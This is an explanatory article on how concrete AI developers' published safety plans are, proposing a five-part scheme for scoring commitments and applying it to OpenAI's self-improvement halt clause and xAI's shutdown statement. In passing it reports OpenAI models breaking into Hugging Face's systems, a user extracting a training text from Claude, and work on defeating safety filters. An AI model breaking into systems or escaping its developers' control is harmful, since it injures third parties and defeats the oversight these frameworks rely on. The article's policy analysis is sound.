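# How concrete are AI developers' plans for preventing harm?

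## What plans for harms do AI developers publish, and what makes one concrete?

A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. They also publish plans for preventing the severe harms that these models could cause or help people to cause. The plans mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up. The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

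Some of these plans are much more specific than others. A plan is concrete to the extent that its wording specifies what will happen, so that outsiders could check whether it does. A company may be sincere about a vague plan and act well under it, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what it will do.

### How safety frameworks arose

In 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies and helped Anthropic write the first one, which Anthropic released that September. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own, which had a similar structure but new terminology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

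That structure is conditional because nobody knew in 2023 which dangerous abilities later models would have, or when. The developers promised that if a model turned out to be able to do a certain thing, they would have certain safeguards in place before going further. The "if" half of the promise is the trigger, which obliges a developer to act. Most frameworks use a capability threshold, which is a trigger defined by what a model can do. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model crosses one threshold when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy is not to release such a model until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk.

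Governments then turned a few companies' practice into something like an industry norm. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, announced that each signatory would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below that level. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit.

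Twelve of these twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected the public versions of every framework for *Silent Revision* (2026). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework.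 None of the twelve is Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, have not published a framework either.

The group of developers that publish plans is stable, but they keep revising the plans. Anthropic's is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4 and in force since July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

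### The other documents, and how far each one binds

A safety framework is a set of commitments that a company writes for itself and can change. Anthropic describes its own as "a voluntary framework". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used stronger words, describing the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that text in February 2026. The employee who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. Some laws now give frameworks a degree of legal force, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

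A system card is the document released with a model that reports its tests and safeguards. It covers past work on one model, as of one date, so it contains few promises. Zhu left system cards out of the count of commitments for this reason. They are still useful as evidence, and an outsider checking whether a company ran the tests in its framework will usually start with them. Developers in California can also use them to meet a legal duty to publish transparency reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

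Anthropic added two more kinds of document with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One is the risk report, a periodic publication in which a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules on the timing, contents, redaction and external review of these reports. Anthropic has therefore committed to producing them, but most of their content is its own judgement about its models.

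The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. The goals can be very specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for defeating its own filters against chemical and biological weapons requests that did at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported in October that the company had met this goal, with its automated system matching or beating the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Another goal, the first phase of a study of extreme security measures, was due on 15 May 2026. Ten days before that date, as the roadmap allowed, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the staff for something else.

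Leaders' essays and public statements are the least binding. Chief executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman write at length about where AI is heading, mixing predictions, hopes and proposals for governments, but they attach no procedure to them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute observed that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. Some company posts are similar. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before certain training runs continue, but that sentence doesn't say who would require it. OpenAI called the full version of such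 documentation an "aspirational north star".

### The parts of a concrete plan

Suppose a factory above a trout stream has a valve that sometimes leaks. The owner could tell the town, "We take leaks seriously and will respond as appropriate, which may include closing the line." Or the owner could say, "If valve 3 leaks more than one litre an hour, the shift manager will shut the line within thirty minutes and enter the time in a log that the town inspector can read."

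The second promise has five parts that the first lacks. The table lists them next to a real promise from Anthropic's roadmap. That promise is about the company's "constitution", which describes how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic publishes this text and trains its models on it.

| Part | The factory | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Valve 3 leaks more than one litre an hour | Anthropic deploys a model trained on an updated constitution |
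| Action | Shut the line | Update the public text to match |
| Responsible party | The shift manager | Anthropic, with no named officer |
| Deadline | Thirty minutes | Ninety days |
| Evidence | A log open to the inspector | The public text, but not the training text |

The responsible party is the named person or body that must decide or act. The factory's promise is a falsifiable commitment, meaning that an outsider can name an observation that would show it had been broken. Here that would be a high reading at noon and no closure in the log by half past twelve. Anthropic's promise is good by the standards of the field but weak on evidence. An outsider can see when the public constitution changes but has no regular way of seeing the version used in training. The one exception was in 2025, when, according to the Future of Life Institute, a user extracted a text of this kind from Claude Opus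 4.5 and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic.

"As appropriate" and "may include" in the owner's first version are discretionary language, wording that leaves the action to the promiser's judgement. Such phrases are common in frameworks and tend to appear in the most important commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies used wording like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development.

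To be concrete, a plan with numerical thresholds also needs a procedure for acting on them. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks far more than most developers do, as METR noted, so its triggers look precise. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

### Concrete, strict, adequate, kept

A plan can be concrete without being strict or adequate. Suppose the owner raises the limit from one litre an hour to a thousand. The plan still has all five parts and the inspector can check the promise as easily as before, so it is just as concrete. It is less strict, because it requires less of the factory. If fifty litres an hour is enough to kill the trout, the plan is also inadequate, because the factory could keep its promise and still kill them.

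A strict plan can still be inadequate. A factory owner's plan to shut the line at the first drop from valve 3 is strict, but it is useless if the dangerous leak is at valve 7. Judging compliance, meaning whether the factory does what it promised, requires looking at its conduct as well as its plan. A neighbouring factory might promise only to act "as appropriate" but have a manager who closes the line at every drip. The trout are safest there, but the town could not have known that beforehand and has no assurance that the next manager will do the same.

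In real cases too, a commitment's strictness, its concreteness and the company's practice can vary separately. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy without lowering any of its existing safeguards, so the promise became less strict but current practice did not change. An escape clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment if, say, competitors do not match it, also lowers strictness. Whether it lowers concreteness depends on how precisely the company has drafted it. The Future of Life Institute judged that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what the companies did, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Stelling and colleagues give a similar caution about their own scores, since a documented commitment may not reflect what happens inside the company.

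### Commitments and forecasts

A commitment is a statement that the speaker will do something, while a forecast is a statement that something will or may happen, whoever brings it about. A factory owner who promises to shut down a production line but keeps it running has broken a promise, whereas one who wrongly predicts twice as many trout by 2035 has only made a mistake. The trout forecast is more specific than many safety promises because it gives a quantity and a date, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

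AI developers tend to write about benefits as forecasts and about harms as commitments. On the web page that introduces its safety framework, Anthropic makes a loose forecast that AI "could accelerate scientific discoveries, revolutionize healthcare, enhance our education system". The policy linked below it contains commitments. Scoring both on the same scale would be misleading, because a dated prediction about medicine could score higher than a carefully drafted duty to withhold a dangerous model. Readers can fairly ask what a forecast predicts will happen, how much of it and by when. Asking who is responsible and what would prove a breach only makes sense once a developer has committed to making something happen.

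Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a sentence is a commitment, a description or a forecast. OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" it has sufficiently minimised the risks, which reads like a description of habit. Zhu counts such sentences as the strongest kind of commitment because policy documents use the present tense for standing obligations, and that seems right. Anthropic's roadmap goals are harder to place. The filter-testing goal begins like a promise, with "We will establish", but ends with a forecast, stating "moderate confidence" that the company can do it. The most natural reading is that this is a concrete commitment to try, though not a firm one.

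### Why outsiders want specifics

Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions, assess whether its planned responses are adequate, or determine whether it kept its word. The Federation of American Scientists gave an early example from Anthropic's first policy, which called for stronger safeguards once access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". Reasonable people will disagree about what "substantially" means. Because safeguards cost money, a developer that did not share the policy's aims would have a reason to decide that an increase in risk was not substantial.

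*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that one company's precautions do less good if its rivals do not take comparable ones, and a rival can only match a threshold if it can work out what the threshold means. Regulation now relies on developers' frameworks too. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and California's Senate Bill 53 both build on them, and the California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A court would presumably find it easier to establish that a company missed a specific deadline than that its response was not "appropriate".

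There is a serious case for leaving some parts of a plan open. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists wanted more numbers, but it also worried that developers might follow outdated checklists instead of using their judgement. These concerns weigh against precise triggers, because nobody yet knows how to measure exactly when a model becomes dangerous, but they are a much weaker reason not to specify who decides, by when, and what record outsiders will see. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some of the methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

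## How can the concreteness of a written promise be scored?

Researchers in politics, accounting and climate finance measured how specific promises are well before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. Some sorted whole promises into checkable and uncheckable ones, while others counted names and figures or trained software to recognise vague wording. No single method suits AI developers' plans, but each has a part that would be useful for scoring them.

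### Methods from other fields

To study whether politicians keep their promises, researchers first have to decide what counts as a promise. Terry Royed's 1996 comparison of the Reagan and Thatcher governments used a yes-or-no rule that much later work has followed. A sentence in a manifesto is a pledge only if it commits the party to an action or outcome and a researcher can objectively establish whether that action or outcome took place. "We will cut the basic rate of income tax to 20 per cent" meets this standard, but "We will build a fairer country" doesn't, because two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it had happened.

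Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, applied a common definition of this kind to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Pledges were significantly more likely to be fulfilled if the party entered government, and most likely if it governed alone. These results went against the popular view of politicians as habitual promise-breakers. Obtaining them required first setting aside the vague sentences in the manifestos.

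Election researchers can usually find the evidence to check a clear pledge, because governments act mostly in public, through laws, budgets and official statistics. An AI company tests its models on its own computers, so its promise to stop training at a certain test result could be clear and still impossible to check from outside. A rating scheme for AI promises therefore has to score the availability of evidence separately from the clarity of the wording.

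Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, took a more mechanical approach. Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called Form 10-K, and investors have long complained that these descriptions are boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu ran software over the risk sections to pick out the names of people, places and organisations, along with sums of money, percentages, dates and times. They then divided by length:

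specificity = number of specific names and figures ÷ total number of words

The stock market reacted more to filings with more specific risk sections, and analysts could better assess the risks of the companies that filed them. So a crude count seems to measure something readers can use.

This measure works much less well on promises. The factory owner's detailed promise about valve 3 is 33 words long, and the software might count two time expressions in it, for a specificity of about 0.06. Suppose the owner instead writes, "Since March 2019 our Geneva and Lyon offices have worked with the Red Cross, UNESCO and Oxford University on water safety." This sentence commits the factory to nothing, but it has six names and dates in 21 words, for a specificity of about 0.29.

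Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by separating commitments from everything else before measuring them. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, they trained a language model on paragraphs that people had labelled. The model first found the paragraphs about climate, then those that contained commitments, and then judged whether each commitment was specific. The result is an index of "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost the speaker nothing:

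cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

The cheap talk index is the share of a company's climate commitment paragraphs that are non-specific, so a company with 40 such paragraphs, 30 of them non-specific, scores 0.75. Bingler and colleagues calculated it for 14,584 annual reports by large companies from 2010 to 2020. Companies that publicly supported voluntary climate disclosure had more cheap talk, while companies whose investors engaged with them on climate in a targeted way had less. A high index also helped to predict more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions. The emissions result matters for AI because it is some evidence that vague promises go with worse conduct, at least in this sample, though it doesn't show that vagueness causes the conduct.

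Because the index is a proportion, it doesn't measure how much a company has promised. A company that makes one specific commitment and no vague ones scores zero, the best possible score. A company that makes 100 specific commitments and 50 vague ones gets a worse score, 0.33, even though outsiders can hold it to 100 times as many specific commitments.

The most similar existing task is corporate promise verification, which is a task for language software. *ML-Promise* (Seki and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for this task, contains about 3,000 passages from companies' environmental and social reports in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Annotators recorded whether each passage contained a promise and whether the company supported it with evidence. They also rated how clearly the evidence matched the promise (clear, not clear or misleading) and noted when the promise could be verified,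 from "already" to more than five years ahead. In 2025, these four judgements became a shared task at SemEval, an annual competition in language processing. Software was generally better at spotting a promise than at judging the clarity of the evidence for it.

Separate labels are more informative than one overall grade because they show what is missing. But "evidence" in *ML-Promise* means the support a company offers in its report, such as a description of a recycling programme it has already started. For a safety commitment, evidence that would later show whether the company kept its word is more useful.

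### AI risks in company filings

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched the same kind of annual filings that Hope, Hu and Lu studied for AI-related keywords, covering more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the section that describes their business.

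The disclosures grew more in volume than in detail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. They found broad boilerplate in every group. The most common subjects were legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with new laws or the danger of falling behind rivals. The large technology firms often attributed societal harms to misuse by other people, and when they did discuss risks from their own systems, they tended to use general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for instance, warned that "there can be no assurance" that AI would improve its products.

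None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities, even though the ten technology firms among them include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, which all have safety frameworks, directly or through a subsidiary, that deal with such capabilities. This is partly because a 10-K filing covers risks to the business and its investors, which are not the same as risks to the public. False or incomplete filings can lead to fines and lawsuits, but that threat has not produced specific language about AI, and it may even discourage companies from admitting technical weaknesses.

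Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how common AI risk disclosure is much better than they measured how vague it is. They judged boilerplate by reading the disclosures, without a systematic measure, and recommend that later researchers develop one.

### A scheme for rating AI developers' promises

The following scheme is original to this reference. It combines parts of the methods above, and nobody has validated it. It is narrower than the percentage scale that Stelling and colleagues use to compare whole frameworks with established risk management, because it scores one commitment at a time. A rater gives each of the commitment's five parts 0 if it is absent, 1 if the developer names it but leaves it to judgement, and 2 if an outsider could check it, for a total from 0 to 10.

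| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | No condition | A condition open to interpretation, such as a "substantial" increase in risk | A condition that the facts would settle |
| Action | No act | A general response, or any act qualified by "may" or "as appropriate" | A definite act |
| Responsible party | Nobody | "We", or the company as a whole | A particular office or body |
| Deadline | None | "Promptly" or "regularly" | A date or a length of time |
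| Evidence | None | A record that the developer can withhold or reshape | A public event, or a record that outsiders are certain to see |

For the first four parts, "an outsider could check it" means that an outsider with all of the company's internal records could check it. Otherwise, a company's secrecy would lower every score. For example, the trigger gets 1 if its wording would still leave that person unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Only the evidence score depends on what real outsiders can see.

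An action scores at most 1 if the developer says only that it "may" take it, even if the action is as drastic as deleting a model, because discretionary language doesn't commit the developer to acting. Escape clauses go in a separate note and don't change the score, because they can be precise too. For example, a company could allow itself to drop a safeguard thirty days after a named rival does so.

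The scheme also has a yes-or-no test, borrowed from the election researchers. A commitment counts as falsifiable if its action and evidence both score 2 and its trigger or deadline also scores 2. Only one of those last two is required because some promises need no trigger. A promise to publish a report by 1 March applies whatever happens, and anyone can check on 2 March whether the report exists.

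The factory owner's detailed promise scores 10. The vague version scores 3, with 1 point each for the trigger, the action and the responsible party.

Forecasts are scored on different parts from commitments, because nobody has to bring a forecast about. The rater gives 0 to 2 points each for the outcome, its size, its date, its probability and the evidence that would settle it. For probability, a percentage earns 2, "likely" earns 1, and "could" earns 0 because it fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. For example, a prediction that a stream will have twice as many trout by 2035 gets 2 each for outcome, size and date. It includes no probability and no fish count that would settle it, so its total is 6. A 6 for a forecast is not equivalent to a 6 for a commitment, so averaging them would make no sense.

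### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas. One area is AI self-improvement, an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could appear faster than its staff could find and control the risks.

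A model reaches the Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a "generational model improvement", such as from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

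This wording dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. But two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) applied the 2025 definition of the Critical level in cybersecurity, almost word for word, to a new model, Astra. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released at that level, so the halt clause applies to the next level, Critical.

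The trigger scores 1 because the number in its definition depends on things that OpenAI has not specified. The framework gives "4 weeks" as an example of one-fifth of the time a normal generation took in 2024, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, 14 weeks later. Counting until the public could use o3, in April 2025, gives 31 weeks. One-fifth of the time is a little under three weeks or a little over six, depending on which dates the rater picks. OpenAI also doesn't define "several months" precisely or give a test for a "superhuman" research scientist. Even with all of OpenAI's records, an outsider might not be able to decide whether a model had reached the level. OpenAI makes that decision partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

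The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the indicators aren't measurable. It proposes that OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. This trigger would score 2 if the company and the independent body agreed on the set of tasks beforehand. The post also argues that OpenAI's threshold would take effect too late. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the score, which doesn't measure how strict a threshold is.

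People have already disagreed over such triggers in cybersecurity, where the Critical level has the same halt clause. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The first model OpenAI designated Critical, on 1 September, was Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in.

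The promised **action** scores 2 because "halt further development" is a definite act, not qualified by "may". A stricter rater could give it 1, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the halt covers one model or all of its frontier research. A 2 seems fairer because the phrase plainly covers at least the model that crossed the threshold, and anyone with the training logs could tell whether work on that model had stopped.

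By itself, the condition for ending the halt requires OpenAI only to have "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do on paper. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during its development. OpenAI would therefore have to do more than write a standard, but it would decide for itself what was sufficient.

The halt clause scores 2 for **responsible party**. Alone it would score 0, because it is an instruction with no subject, but an appendix on decision-making makes clear who would have to answer for a failure to halt. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff whom the leadership appoints, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The leadership can also decide without the advisory group. A committee of the board can review the decision,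 and the board may reverse it.

The promise scores **0 for deadline** because OpenAI has set no limit on the time between a worrying test result and a decision about the threshold, or between that decision and the halt. The framework's fast-track procedure for urgent risks doesn't specify a number of hours or days. The word "until" in the promise covers only when the halt may end, not when it must begin.

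**Evidence: 1.** OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning "for major deployments", with redactions where it considers them necessary. The halt clause concerns models still in development. If OpenAI never released a model, this promise would not require it to publish anything about that model, whether or not it had halted work on it.

The commitment scores 6 out of 10 in total and is not falsifiable. It fails on the evidence, the trigger and the deadline.

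An escape clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. This clause is more detailed than most of its kind. It is unclear whether it could also shorten a halt, though a lower standard would presumably be quicker to specify.

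In the other provision, OpenAI says it expects to "further update" the framework before any of its models reaches the Critical level. This is a forecast rather than an exemption, but it makes the halt clause look provisional, as if the company had never planned to apply the clause in its 2025 form. The forecast turned out to be wrong for cybersecurity, since OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

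### xAI's shutdown statement

xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* includes a response to emergencies. If xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has developed a more targeted response. The scores below apply to that 2025 wording, and any later edition would need a rating of its own.

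**Trigger: 1.** The condition is about the right thing, but "materially" and "unjustifiably" are both matters of opinion. "Unjustifiably" is the bigger problem because it implies that a material increase in the risk of catastrophe could sometimes be justified, without indicating what would justify it. The condition also depends on xAI having made a determination, so the company could avoid triggering it by not reaching a conclusion.

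**The action scores 1.** A full shutdown is completely definite and would score 2 on its own, but the word "may" caps it at 1. Strictly speaking, "may" only gives xAI permission to do something it could have done anyway.

**Responsible party: 1.** xAI writes "we", which identifies the company and no particular person or body within it.

The sentence scores **0 for deadline** because it doesn't limit how long xAI can wait before starting the shutdown. "Temporarily" loosely limits how long the shutdown lasts.

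The sentence scores 0 for **evidence** because it doesn't mention any record of whether xAI has concluded that its chatbot Grok is dangerous. Users would notice if Grok went offline. But if xAI failed to shut it down, Grok would keep running as usual, and nobody outside the company would know whether xAI had reached that conclusion.

The total is 3, the same as for the factory owner's vague promise about leaks. Replacing "may" with "will" would raise the score to 4 and make the statement a commitment, but outsiders still couldn't detect a breach.

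Comparing OpenAI's 6 directly with xAI's 3 would be unfair, because the 6 draws on rules from elsewhere in OpenAI's framework, while the 3 is for one sentence. The table therefore includes OpenAI's halt clause and threshold scored on their own.

| Part | OpenAI, threshold and halt clause alone | OpenAI, with the rest of its framework | xAI, sentence alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
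| Action | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Responsible party | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Falsifiable | No | No | No |

On this basis the two companies tie at 3. The tie is a little misleading, because OpenAI loses a point for an instruction without a subject and xAI gains one for the word "we". The difference in the action row matters more. General rules elsewhere in xAI's framework might raise its scores for responsible party or evidence, but its shutdown commitment will not be falsifiable while it contains the word "may". OpenAI could make its commitment falsifiable without changing the action, by adopting a measurable trigger and promising to publish every decision about the Critical level within a fixed number of days.

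Hope, Hu and Lu's software would give both "halt further development" and "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" a specificity of zero, because neither contains a name, a date or a figure.

### How far raters agree

Several of these scores are open to argument, and a scheme is of little use if its results depend on who applies it. The usual check is to have two people rate the same passages separately and compare their answers. The simple percentage of matching answers is too generous, though, because two people who guessed at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

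kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 commitments is falsifiable. They give the same answer for 80, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater answers "yes" half of the time. If they guessed at that rate, they would both answer "yes" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the commitments and both answer "no" for another 0.25, so the chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the raters achieved 60% of the agreement available beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

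The study of company filings shows why the correction matters. Two of its authors independently sorted the sentences about AI risk by subject. The table shows the results, with the last column calculated from the other two by rearranging the formula.

| Type of risk | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 | 55% |
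| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 | 82% |
| Societal | 93% | 0.82 | 61% |

Reputational risk has the highest raw agreement but only the third-highest kappa. Few sentences were about reputation, so two raters who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed on most sentences. If each rater applied the label to one sentence in ten, chance agreement would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which is the figure in the table.

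If falsifiable AI commitments are rare, two raters could report 95% agreement mainly because they both judged almost every commitment unfalsifiable, while disagreeing about the few that might be falsifiable. Anyone who publishes ratings should report kappa for each of the five parts alongside the raw agreement. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, weighted kappa is better because it treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

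There is no natural pass mark for agreement between raters. In their widely used scale, Landis and Koch (1977) called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Raters can also agree perfectly on a bad measure, such as the number of proper names in the factory owner's sentence about Geneva and Lyon.

Nobody has yet measured how well raters agree when they use the five-part scheme. Judging by the OpenAI passage, they would probably agree that there is no deadline and disagree most over whether "halt further development" deserves a 1 or a 2. They would also need to decide in advance how much of the surrounding document to read, because that choice alone moved OpenAI's total from 3 to 6. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasons with each of their 780 scores, and doing the same here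 would let readers see exactly where they disagree with a rating.

### What the scores can hide

Any method that counts details encourages padding. A company that knew its frameworks would be scored with Hope, Hu and Lu's index could raise its score by listing its offices, partners and certifications. The five-part scheme is harder to pad, because a date earns points only if it is the deadline for the action. But trivial promises can still score well. "The head of safety will post a summary of our annual safety conference on our website within seven days of the event" would score 10 but do little to make anyone safer. Election researchers have the same difficulty when a pledge to rename a ministry counts as much as a pledge to reform the health service. The scheme doesn't measure importance, so a rater has to choose the commitments that matter before scoring them.

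Adding up the five scores can also hide a fatal gap. Anthropic's ninety-day promise about its public constitution gets 2 each for trigger, action and deadline, and 1 each for responsible party and evidence. It scores 8 out of 10 but fails the falsifiability test because its evidence is weak. By contrast, "A risk report will appear on this website by 1 March" has no trigger and no responsible party and scores only 6, but it passes. The five separate scores and the falsifiability test are therefore more informative than the total. A total also weights the five parts equally, and there is no strong argument for doing so. Most outsiders would probably give up a named officer for better evidence.

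The scheme also slightly underrates promises that need no trigger. A developer that promises never to do something gets 0 for the trigger, although an unconditional promise is clearer than a conditional one. The falsifiability test only partly corrects this, because a permanent ban may have no deadline either. Raters should mark such cases by hand and not treat the lost points as a sign of vagueness.

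Safety frameworks are long and change often, so having language models rate them would save time. Bingler and colleagues used one to classify more than 14,000 annual reports, which people could hardly have done by hand. But the *ML-Promise* results suggest caution, since software was worse at judging clarity, the label nearest to concreteness, than at finding promises. A model might also give credit for a confident tone, or overlook a commitment written as a plain description, such as "We do not deploy". These mistakes would tend to recur in every document, so rating more documents wouldn't cancel them out. Using a model from one of the companies being rated would also create an obvious conflict of interest.

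People therefore need to check a random sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this for their keyword search by reading 385 of the matches, and found only two that weren't about AI. They point out that this tested whether the matches were relevant, not how many relevant passages the search had missed. To check a language model for both problems, two people would need to rate a sample of its results and also read some complete frameworks, looking for commitments it had missed. If the model's kappa with each person were about as high as their kappa with each other, it would be reasonable to use the model for the rest and repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions changed.

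## What do existing scorecards measure, and what have they found?

Several outside groups publish scorecards that rate AI developers side by side. All of them combine concreteness with other qualities, such as how complete or strict a company's plans are and how the company has behaved. The combinations differ so much that Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta on some scorecards and a point behind it on another.

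### GovAI's grading rubric

By September 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had published safety frameworks, and another thirteen companies had promised to. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thought that regulators might one day have to judge these documents and that outsiders should start learning how to do so.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets out seven criteria in three groups. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can be confident that the framework would work and that the company will follow it.

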